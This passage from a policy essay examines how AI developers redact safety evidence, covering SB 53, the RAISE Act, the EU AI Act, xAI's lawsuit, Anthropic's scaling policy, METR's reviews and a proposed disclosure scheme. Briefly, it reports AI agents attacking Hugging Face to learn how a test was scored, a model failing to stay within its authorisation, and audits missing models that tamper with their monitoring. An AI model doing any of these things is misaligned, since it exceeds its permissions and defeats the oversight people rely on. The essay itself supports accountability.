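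SB 53 deals with some of these problems. It bars developers from punishing certain employees for reporting to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company, and from using a contract to stop them. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the act, or that its activities, even if legal, create a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway, whereas an intelligence agency has to show only that it probably would have.

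Larger developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. They do not have to share a report with an officer or director accused in it. Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard, by contrast, controlled a step in delivering the complaint against her.

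Critics object mainly to how few people the act protects. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. The final text covers employees responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who found a dangerous result while doing other work might not qualify. California's general whistleblower law could still protect that engineer for reporting a violation, but not for reporting a danger that broke no rule. Contractors and outside testers also appear to be excluded, although developers may rely on them to find problems.

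The word "illusion" is too strong for the safety staff the act covers, who are in a better legal position than intelligence officers in several ways. The criticism is largely right for other staff.

### New York and the European Union

New York's legislature passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Hattingh (2026) writes in *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* that the bill let the attorney general and the state's homeland security division request the unredacted version of a developer's safety protocol. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating amendments that brought it closer to SB 53, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Hattingh notes that the act also exempts trade secrets from public disclosure.

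Unlike California, New York is creating an office within its Department of Financial Services to oversee the largest developers and publish an annual report. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident. With experience, this specialised office could become better than any body in California at recognising a normal disclosure and noticing an unusual redaction. But it will answer to the governor, so it will be less independent than a legislative committee.

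The European Union relies more on giving regulators access. Under its AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation and provide it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. The Commission can also evaluate a model and request access to its source code. Article 78 requires officials to protect trade secrets and to request only what is strictly necessary for assessing risk or using their powers under the act. Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice on safety also agree to give the AI Office their safety frameworks without redactions. They publish a summary where necessary, and may omit sensitive commercial information from it.

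This arrangement treats secrecy from competitors and secrecy from the regulator as separate questions, which SB 53 does only for certain reports. European officials can therefore check whether a public summary matches the full document. But citizens have to trust the AI Office to make that check, much as Sagar said they must trust legislative committees.

European law also gives more protection to employees who disclose trade secrets. The EU's 2016 directive on trade secrets protects someone who reveals wrongdoing in the general public interest, even if they don't limit the disclosure to officials. A 2019 directive on whistleblowers, which the AI Act extends to violations of its own rules, lets people go public if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent. An American employee who took a trade secret to the press would have no comparable federal immunity.

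### xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

A lawsuit by SpaceXAI, which Elon Musk founded as xAI, is testing how much secrecy American developers can demand. The company sued California in December 2025 over AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. The summary must cover twelve topics, including where the data came from, whether the developer bought or licensed it, and whether it contains personal information. Unlike SB 53, AB 2013 has no exception for trade secrets.

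xAI called California's training data law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" in a complaint quoted in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The company argued that the law took its property without compensation, forced it to speak in violation of the First Amendment, and was too vague. The day after suing, it published a limited summary of its training data that it said revealed no trade secrets.

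Judge Jesus Bernal refused in March 2026 to suspend California's AI training data law. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he accepted that datasets might be trade secrets but found xAI's account of its own too abstract. The company had conceded that many developers use overlapping datasets, and it did not claim that its own were unique or that it cleaned them distinctively. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's complaint about xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals".

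The government often succeeds with claims almost as general as xAI's, as the Air Force did in *Reynolds*. A private company has to identify its secret specifically, but it can file the details under seal if a public description would reveal the secret. xAI may still do that later in the case. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic had already published summaries without apparent difficulty, which makes it harder for xAI to explain why its secrets are different.

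The free speech argument is more serious. Bernal saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on it, but not the likelihood required for an early order. xAI wants the courts to apply strict scrutiny, which would require California to show that the law is closely fitted to a compelling interest. Bernal applied a less demanding test, treating the summaries as commercial speech because they help customers choose between products. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for xAI could endanger SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law. LawAI also expects that xAI's arguments would call many other disclosure rules into question if courts accepted them.

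A Ninth Circuit panel heard xAI's appeal on November 18, 2026, and appeared sceptical, according to *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026). *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) found no decision as of November 28. The duty to publish remains in force, and the appeal concerns only whether to suspend it while the case continues.

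Nine days before the hearing, the same court blocked a California rule requiring companies to publish reports on climate-related financial risk, which it thought probably violated the First Amendment. The court allowed the state's emissions disclosure rule for now, so companies must still report emissions from their own operations and energy use, according to Mayer Brown's *U.S. Court Of Appeals For The Ninth Circuit Issues Ruling* (2026).

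That distinction probably helps California defend AB 2013, because the source of a dataset is a fact about a company's own operations. It is less favorable to SB 53, which requires developers to publish risk assessments. Hattingh expected SB 53 to be safer than AB 2013, partly because it exempts trade secrets and concerns threats to life. Those features are a good defense against a claim that the state has taken property, but the trade secret exemption does not answer the objection that the law compels speech. To answer that objection, California would have to argue that catastrophic risk gives it a stronger interest than investors' need for climate information does.

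### When a developer's information is also classified

The executive order on classification covers information that the US government owns, produces or controls, or that others produce for it. A company's own test results may be classified if the company did the tests under a secret government contract or used classified material to design them, but not merely because the results are dangerous. The Atomic Energy Act, by contrast, automatically restricts information about the design of nuclear weapons, and the government has long maintained that this includes information that private people produce. No court has settled the question, so the status of a model's answer about bomb design could be uncertain.

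Classification would override many of the rules for trade secrets. An employee who gave classified results to California's attorney general could be immune under trade secret law and still face prosecution under the Espionage Act. Using the reporting procedure for intelligence employees and contractors would be safer, but it covers only problems with an intelligence activity. State officials without clearances could not read the evidence. SB 53 permits redactions for national security and does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. AB 2013 exempts national security systems that only a federal entity can use, and the EU's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for defence or national security.

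A developer could also benefit in court if the government intervened and claimed the state secrets privilege, as it did in the *Jeppesen* case. A suit that might have continued under a protective order could then end without anyone examining the company's conduct.

Classification would subject a developer's secrets to some government oversight that ordinary trade secrets don't receive. An inspector general could examine the agency that worked with the developer, and the intelligence committees could demand the agency's files if the work was an intelligence activity. But their authority is over the agency, so they might learn little about decisions the company made alone. The agency's permanently valuable records would also fall under the 25-year declassification rule. Even then, the Freedom of Information Act has a separate exemption for trade secrets, so the agency could declassify a developer's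 test results and still refuse to release them.

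## How AI developers now justify decisions with confidential information

American law lets AI developers decide most of what they redact, so a company's own safety policy largely determines who sees the evidence behind its decisions. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published detailed rules on who sees this evidence. The rules are voluntary, and the company issued five versions of them between February and July 2026. California's SB 53 penalizes developers for misrepresenting their compliance with a safety framework, but Anthropic handles its duties under that law in a separate document, so the penalty may not cover a broken promise in the voluntary policy.

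### Promises that depend on competitors

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It does not promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations alone. Instead, it makes three commitments that depend on its competitors:

| Situation | Evidence Anthropic needs | What it promises |
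|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead | It has a "highly capable" model or will imminently develop one, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors are careful | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall risk reduction, delaying if necessary |
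| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better and that Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

A model is "highly capable" if it crosses the policy's threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic would consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold would also be met if Anthropic observed or expected AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as they could without much help from AI, provided automation was a plausible cause and further acceleration seemed likely.

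These commitments do not require Anthropic to delay anything if it lacks evidence about its rivals. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it will often lack enough information and will have to use its best judgment. Much of the relevant evidence will be rivals' trade secrets or Anthropic's guesses about them, so outsiders will find it hard to dispute a claim that a competitor is close behind.

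The policy partly makes up for this with a disclosure rule. If Anthropic thinks the industry is creating a high level of risk but decides to proceed partly because its own models add little to that risk, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and how the comparison affected its decision. If this argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that appoints some of the directors, must both approve. But Anthropic may redact the comparison before publishing it.

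The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company relax its required safeguards if a rival develops or releases a dangerous system without comparable protection. OpenAI must announce the change and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's and share information to support the claim that they are stronger. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework says only that the company's adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

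OpenAI's clause is the easiest of these to hold a company to, because OpenAI has to announce when it uses it. Anthropic could privately conclude that it has no significant lead and continue.

### Anthropic's change to its pause commitment

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. But a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer was passing the same capability thresholds without equivalent protection, as long as Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to regulate.

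The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on February 24, 2026 went much further. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and careful developers would lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. The company said this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

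Anyone can assess most of this argument because it depends on reasoning about incentives rather than secret evidence. But outsiders cannot check the forecast, because the policy does not name any competitor that would ignore a pause or estimate how far behind competitors are. Under the company's rules, the board approves changes to the policy in consultation with the Trust, so the people who could ask for evidence for the forecast before the change were mostly inside the company or tied to it.

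In April, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, according to its version history (Anthropic, 2026). The clarification does not oblige it to pause.

Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, later included the February change in a list of reasons to question what Anthropic stands for. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, describes how Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, replied with his own list of decisions, including support for SB 53, aggressive filtering of dangerous biology requests and a delay to the Mythos model. These decisions are some evidence that Anthropic will make sacrifices for safety, but they do not show that its forecast about competitors was right.

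### What a Risk Report contains

The February policy also introduced Risk Reports, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. Each report describes the company's tests and safeguards, estimates the remaining risk, and explains whether the benefits of its models justify that risk. The reports cover released models and some models that only employees use. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each report and then share it with the board and the Trust.

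These reports can include facts that embarrass the company. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes a gap in safeguards, disclosed in the August report, that lasted 11 months. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of the risk that its models might act against its wishes. Claude's review can't replace an outside one, because Anthropic trained Claude and the assessment is partly about Claude.

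Anthropic's policy allows it to redact a report to comply with the law, protect intellectual property, prevent harm to the public or preserve someone's privacy, among other reasons. The company must disclose that each redaction exists and try to justify it briefly, but it warns that many justifications will be "very high-level".

Employees are meant to act as a check, since they can object if the public version omits something important. Until July 2026, all staff with regular clearance were entitled to the unredacted report. Anthropic must now give it to at least 200 employees, while the rest receive a version with minimal redactions. The company says some information is important to its risk assessment but too sensitive to circulate widely as it grows. That may be true, but by Pozen's measure the change makes the secret deeper, because fewer people can compare the full text with the published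 one.

### Who reviews the full text

Anthropic must arrange an external review only when a report covers a highly capable model and the report's redactions prevent readers from properly assessing its conclusions. The company decides whether a model qualifies. The responsible scaling officer, the chief executive, the board and the Trust can each decide that the redactions are significant. Since April the Trust has also been able to demand a review whatever the report covers, but the blogger thezvi noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not done so for the August report.

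A full review follows these steps:

1. Anthropic selects the reviewer, consults the board and obtains the Trust's approval. The reviewer needs relevant expertise, must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and should not depend entirely on AI companies for its income or success.
2. Anthropic sends the reviewer the report within a week of sending it to the board and the Trust. It may withhold only what it must to comply with the law or protect its legal rights.
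3. The company asks the reviewer to publish an assessment within 30 days. This has to cover the report's reasoning, any disagreements, and whether the redactions were reasonable and affected those disagreements.
4. The reviewer may not reveal confidential information, but can otherwise publish criticism of the report or of Anthropic's conduct.

A reviewer can therefore tell the public that a redaction is unjustified without revealing the redacted information. But the policy does not require Anthropic to restore the passage. The review also usually comes too late to affect the first decision, because the reviewer receives the report after the chief executive has approved it. Anthropic says that it hopes to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider a report, and may later require this.

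### What METR found in the private version

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, has done most of this reviewing so far. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from developers, but gets free use of their models, including for its own research and engineering.

Anthropic argued in a February Risk Report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR's first review of a Risk Report, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, concludes that the report did not adequately support this. METR (2026) published its original review, an updated one that took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make, and a list of the differences, so readers could see how METR's opinion had changed after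 it dealt with the company.

In the public version of its August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which the company gave a central estimate of just under two and thought it more likely to be too high than too low. But the company also wrote there that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

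The public sentence matched Anthropic's best estimate, so it was not simply false. But the company's safety threshold depended on the number two, and Anthropic did not tell readers that it thought it might already have passed that number. The CIA's public paper on Iraq similarly left out doubts that appeared in the classified estimate. In Anthropic's case, an outsider had read both versions and could report the difference within three months, whereas the Senate's comparison of the Iraq documents took until July 2004.

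METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 5, 2026) agrees that the models in use on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold by then. NDTV quotes METR's judgment that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

### What METR could publish about the acceleration

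The review was part of a larger investigation. From August 12 to October 29, Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with researchers. The company could refuse individual requests, and METR did not ask to use the unreleased models.

Most of the METR staff involved concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear instructions and easily graded results. They would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. The benchmark scores alone gave a factor of 1.9, but other reasonable assumptions about test difficulty gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It subjectively estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80 percent of the increase by October 2026.

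The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models since July, and that the acceleration in its development depended on models of this kind. An outsider who followed only the company's public releases could have missed most of this. Without METR's investigation, the company's internal use of such models could have stayed a deep secret.

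The evidence is still hard to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept control of its conclusions and had the right to say that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

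METR had needed fewer redactions in an earlier project. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risk that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, might cause harm inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies approved which non-public evidence METR could disclose but had no editorial control, according to a thread reposted as Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. METR said that, except where the report noted otherwise, the redacted information was not important to its conclusions. The subject may explain the difference, since details of how a company speeds up its research are more useful to competitors than most facts about its safety monitoring.

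### Reasons for the redactions, and the replies

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its responsible scaling officer, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the causes of the speedup were commercially sensitive and that publishing them could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the danger METR was worried about.

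The argument about a roadmap is reasonable, and would apply even to a developer that did not care about profit. But it supports the same redactions as Anthropic's commercial interest, so outsiders cannot tell which of the two explains a particular redaction. It is also a better reason for hiding research methods than for hiding their effects. NDTV reports that the redactions prevented METR from giving more detailed estimates of the acceleration. A precise estimate might help a rival guess which methods work, but it would usually reveal much less than a description of the methods.

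METR did not endorse Anthropic's reasoning. According to Brinsa, it wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, regretted that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of bottlenecks that might stop progress from accelerating further. METR could say it saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks, but readers could not follow how it reached that view. A government deciding how quickly to act would want this analysis more than almost anything else in the report.

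Brinsa's main objection is that reports may come too late. By the time the public learns about an unreleased model, it may already be helping to build its successor. A report published every few months could then be out of date even if the company redacted nothing.

### A threshold announced to investors

While METR worked, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it also had to describe its risks to investors. In a filing dated November 2, the company warned that it might soon meet its threshold for automated research, according to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*. METR published its findings three days later. On November 10, Anthropic told investors it had determined that it had met the threshold.

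METR's report may have prompted the change, but the timing does not prove it, because McCandlish had already said on November 5 that the company would soon report on where it stood. Federal securities law can make a company pay investors for important misstatements or omissions in the investors' document, which gives that document an advantage over a Risk Report.

The announcement also revealed a problem in the policy. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic based its determination on its rate of progress and the models it expects to build, not on observations of current ones. A day earlier, the company had said in a safety document that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold, though this was uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true.

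But the policy requires an external review only if a report covers a highly capable *model*. If Anthropic as a whole has crossed the threshold but no single model has, it could argue that its next redacted report needs no review. That would be a poor reading, since another part of the policy lists external review among Anthropic's plans for this threshold, but the text should rule it out.

The determination also makes the commitment to delay more relevant, because the commitment covers models that Anthropic will "imminently develop". Whether the commitment applies depends on Anthropic's view of its rivals. OpenAI has publicly said it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028, and Anthropic could cite this as a reason to doubt that it has a clear lead. Anthropic may have better evidence in private, but the public cannot know whether that evidence suggests a clear lead.

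### Two decisions at OpenAI

In September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because in internal tests it had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. This reason is easier to believe than a secret reason for releasing a model, because holding back a product costs the company money. But outsiders would need the test results to judge whether the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had begun releasing in September, had a milder form of the same fault.

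Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed on July 16 that it had been attacked that month. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried out the attack during a test. OpenAI could not keep the attack secret because it was already public, but it still held the records that might explain it.

METR investigated the agents' behaviour and reasoning, and published its report on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's. It concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored, not to steal the answers. The public could compare its findings with OpenAI's account, but both depended on evidence from OpenAI's systems.

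Developers have an interest in how people interpret such incidents. According to Calvin's list, Anthropic told Congress in a letter that its own models' attacks on outside organisations were best understood as the result of a misconfigured test, not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later retreated from that statement. Legislators could not have checked the statement from the letter alone, because they would have needed the records of what the models did and why.

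### Embedded evaluators and outside auditors

On September 12 Amodei proposed that leading AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported the idea. By October Anthropic had chosen METR. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that six METR employees would get access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team, but would not see users' data, legal material or the design of the models.

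METR may publish its analysis of risks, incidents and company practices. Anthropic cannot block publication but can ask METR to remove information in a few categories defined in advance. This rule improves on the terms of METR's study of research acceleration, which let Anthropic redact anything not already public. That study was separate from the new arrangement and began before it, so it is not evidence of how the narrower rule works.

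Anthropic has also approached other evaluators, including Accenture and SecureBio, and plans to divide them into three groups with different levels of access. Some will need Anthropic's permission to publish. OpenAI has said that it will let outside parties evaluate its models, but Anthropic has gone further, with a named evaluator and a set of terms.

The voluntary accord that six technology companies signed at the White House on September 29 calls for internal controls and an external auditor. Punto Informatico treats Anthropic's arrangement with METR as fulfilling both the accord and Amodei's pledge, but an audit of controls can be much narrower than METR's work. An auditor might confirm that a company followed its procedures without checking whether its risk estimate was right. Anthropic's policy already provides for such a procedural review about once a year and expressly excludes "substantive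 outcomes" from it.

No court can enforce the accord, and Anthropic could rewrite its terms for evaluators as it rewrote its pause commitment. A developer covered by an audit law such as Illinois's would need the legislature to change the law before it could do the same.

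## Applying the mechanisms to an AI developer's decision

In the following invented example, an AI developer called Larkfield has trained a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. Larkfield's testers want until mid-June to find out how much the model would help criminals. On March 1 the chief executive decides to release it on April 1 instead, because she has confidential information that a rival, Tarn, will be selling an equally capable model within three months. In public she says only that competitors are close behind.

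Her reason combines a prediction about Tarn with a judgment that, if the prediction is right, releasing early does less harm than waiting. Outsiders can debate that judgment without seeing any secret evidence, so Larkfield should publish it in full. They might reply, for instance, that criminals with two such models are more dangerous than criminals with one. The prediction is harder to check. Larkfield could handle it in eight steps, each of which copies something governments do with secrets:

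| Step | National security model | What made the model work |
|---|---|---|
| Dated statement before release | Presidential finding | No agency may spend money on the operation until the president signs |
| Sealed copy outside the company | Signed copies of findings for the intelligence committees | The White House cannot destroy every copy |
| External reviewer with full access | Senate study of CIA detention | Staff could check the CIA's claims against its own cables |
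| Reviewer who argues against the release | Special advocate | A judge can rule against the government after hearing the advocate |
| Public summary checked against the original | Senate comparison of Iraq statements with the intelligence | The committee could read both versions and publish what it found |
| Recorded dissent | Dissents in a National Intelligence Estimate | The dissenters worked for different departments from the CIA |
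| Fixed opening date | Automatic declassification | Records open unless someone justifies an exemption |
| Consequence for misstatement | British rule that suspects must learn the gist of the case | A minister who withholds too much loses the case |

### Writing the reason down

The chief executive signs and dates the statement before the release. It has to be specific enough to turn out wrong, so it might contain the following:

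- **Claim:** By June 1, Tarn will sell access to a model that scores at least as well as Larkfield's on three named tests of hacking ability.
- **Confidence:** 80 percent.
- **Evidence:** A customer described trying Tarn's model in February, and a supplier mentioned how much computing capacity Tarn had booked. The statement explains how Larkfield got each report and whether both might come from the same person.
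- **Contrary evidence:** Tarn released its last two models later than Larkfield expected.
- **What would prove it wrong:** Tarn releases no such model by June 1. If Larkfield learns before April 1 that Tarn has restarted its training, it will reconsider.
- **Effect on the decision:** Without this claim, Larkfield would wait until mid-June.

The last item makes it harder for Larkfield to use the rival as an excuse for a decision it had already made for commercial reasons. The item on contrary evidence goes beyond what a finding requires. President Reagan could sign a finding that did not mention the CIA deputy director's doubts about Iranian moderates. Deeks notes that American agencies, by contrast, must address contrary evidence when they justify public rules, and that courts strike down rules without an acceptable reason.

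Existing company policies are vaguer. Anthropic's promises about competitors depend on "clear evidence" or "strong evidence", but the company attaches no probabilities to those terms, so nobody could later measure how accurate its judgments were.

Larkfield could write this statement now, but it could also release the model without one. A statute could require a signed statement before a large developer releases a model without finishing its planned tests. In the meantime, Larkfield could put the rule in its published safety framework. California can already fine a large developer for misleading people about whether it follows its framework, so Larkfield would risk a fine if it broke the rule and hid the breach.

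### Keeping a copy the company cannot destroy

John Poindexter could tear up the only signed copy of the Iran finding, and a company could do the same to its own records. Larkfield should give a sealed copy of the file to an outside custodian on the day the chief executive signs it. Its own law firm would be a poor choice because the firm owes its loyalty to Larkfield. An escrow company, which holds property under instructions both sides have agreed to, would be better. The contract must bar Larkfield from withdrawing the file or changing the instructions on its own.

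Larkfield can also publish a cryptographic hash of the file, a short string of characters that a standard program computes from the text. Changing a single comma changes the string, and if the file includes some random characters, nobody can practically work out its contents from the hash. When the file is unsealed, readers can run the same program to confirm that it is the one Larkfield signed. The hash is useless if the file disappears, so it cannot replace the custodian.

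A court could order the custodian to hand over the file, and Larkfield's lawyers may object to this, but a court could usually order Larkfield to hand over its own copy too. The main difference is that the file would still exist if Larkfield lost its copy.

They may also worry that if the customer broke a confidentiality agreement with Tarn, a written account of the conversation could help Tarn sue. This risk is real, but if Larkfield is unwilling to record how it got the information, the public has little reason to accept a decision based on it.

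### Giving the file to a reviewer and an opponent

An external reviewer then checks the statement against Larkfield's records. The closest published model is the embedded assessment, which relies on the kind of inside access that Anthropic has agreed to give METR. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that a company refuse an evaluator's request only for a specific reason, and that it tell the evaluator that reason.

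The first attempts were small. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents, and found several weaknesses the company had not known about. That summer METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. They could not question the model involved, and they had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

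A reviewer also needs to say how much a favourable report is worth. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four levels of assurance:

| Level | Typical length | Rough cost | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Any deliberate concealment |
| Moderate | Months | $1 million or more | Sophisticated fraud and undisclosed training |
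| High | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Elaborate deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
| Very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new ways of evading checks |

They stress that the costs are very uncertain, and in January 2026 they considered the two highest levels not yet feasible. At the limited level, a reviewer would mostly rely on Larkfield's account of what the customer said. At the moderate level, a reviewer could discover that Larkfield had picked the evidence that suited it, but the audit would take longer than the month available. Larkfield's case is easier to review because it involves checking one claim, not the whole company. Someone who already works at Larkfield could read the original emails, interview the staff who spoke to the customer, and look for reports about Tarn that the statement leaves out.

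Another reviewer argues against the claim. They could ask whether the supplier knows what Tarn will use the computers for, and whether Larkfield's earlier predictions about Tarn came true. Published estimates also help test the claim. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* cites an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that in mid-2026 open-weight models, which anyone can download, were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking ability. If Tarn's model is open-weight, Larkfield should explain why it expects Tarn to catch up faster than that.

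A special advocate generally cannot question the person affected after reading the secret file. Larkfield's opponent has more freedom and can keep questioning Larkfield's staff throughout, but cannot ask Tarn, which may know that its own training run failed last week. The opponent can therefore show that Larkfield's evidence is weak but may miss a simple fact that disproves the claim.

Special advocates argue before a judge, but Larkfield's chief executive would be judging her own decision, so someone else has to decide who is right. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), the voluntary White House accord calls for an independent committee of each company's board to review audits and make sure problems are fixed. Larkfield's contract with the reviewers should let such a committee postpone the release, and a law should protect its members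 from dismissal for doing so. Charnock and colleagues would send especially serious disputes to a government body if the company failed to resolve them.

### Checking the public summary

A reviewer who has read the full statement can compare it with what Larkfield tells the public. "Competitors are close behind" would fail this comparison, because it gives no probability or date and does not reveal that the information decided the timing. Without naming Tarn or identifying a source, Larkfield could say that it thinks there is an 80 percent chance that a competitor will sell a comparable model by June 1, that it released early for this reason, and that some of its staff disagreed.

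The reviewer needs a contractual right to publish a verdict without Larkfield's approval. Charnock and colleagues would let a developer redact sensitive details, but the evaluators would control their own conclusions and say whether the redactions matter. Brundage and colleagues would also give companies a chance to correct factual errors, which is reasonable as long as the reviewer reports what changed.

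If the reviewer finds the summary misleading, Larkfield should have to disclose more. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) describes phased disclosure, in which a company reveals further details only if its earlier disclosures prove questionable. Larkfield might first disclose its confidence level, then the type of evidence, and reveal the details only to an official. The prospect of having to disclose more gives Larkfield a reason to write an accurate summary at the start.

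Larkfield might refuse to show anyone the evidence. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) proposes letting a confidential panel examine material too dangerous to publish in a scientific paper. If no panel could examine it, the scientific paper would carry a label saying that its claim was limited. Larkfield's announcement could carry a similar notice that nobody outside the company had checked its reason. Governments seldom attach such notices to secret claims, though secrecy does not prevent them from doing so.

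### Letting staff disagree on the record

The State Department's analysts could dissent from the 2002 estimate on Iraq partly because they did not work for the CIA. Everyone at Larkfield ultimately works for the chief executive, so an employee who disagrees with her takes a greater risk.

Anthropic's staff can anonymously report possible violations of its safety policy, and at least one recipient is an executive outside the chain of command of the official in charge of the policy. If the report is about that official, a board member must also receive it. Anthropic also promises not to use contracts to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly. But the reporting channel is for violations, and an analyst who thinks an estimate of 80 percent should be 50 percent is not reporting one. The urgent concern procedure for intelligence employees has the same gap.

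Larkfield should therefore name the people entitled to dissent, such as the heads of testing and security, and ask each to write down a probability before hearing the chief executive's. It should put their figures and reasons in the sealed file unedited. The law should protect them from punishment for what they write, even if the company has broken no rule. Otherwise the file may contain only agreement, which later readers could mistake for confidence.

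### Opening the file on a fixed date

This step should be easier for a company than for a government. An agency may need to protect an informant for decades, but Larkfield's prediction about Tarn is worth little once June 1 has passed. The custodian could publish the file after a year, except for passages that would identify the customer, reveal a hacking method or expose another company's lasting trade secrets.

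Similarly, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes letting researchers announce that they are withholding material and why, then release it once the risks have fallen or defences exist. That condition is sensible for dangerous code, but in Larkfield's case it would let the company decide when the risk had fallen far enough. With a fixed date, Larkfield would have to justify any further secrecy, and the reviewer should decide whether to allow it.

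A contract could achieve this, but Larkfield might later persuade the custodian to change the terms, so a statute would be more reliable. The statute should state the opening date before companies submit anything, because under *Monsanto* a company has a weak claim for compensation if it knew when it handed over data that the government might publish it.

### Making a false reason costly

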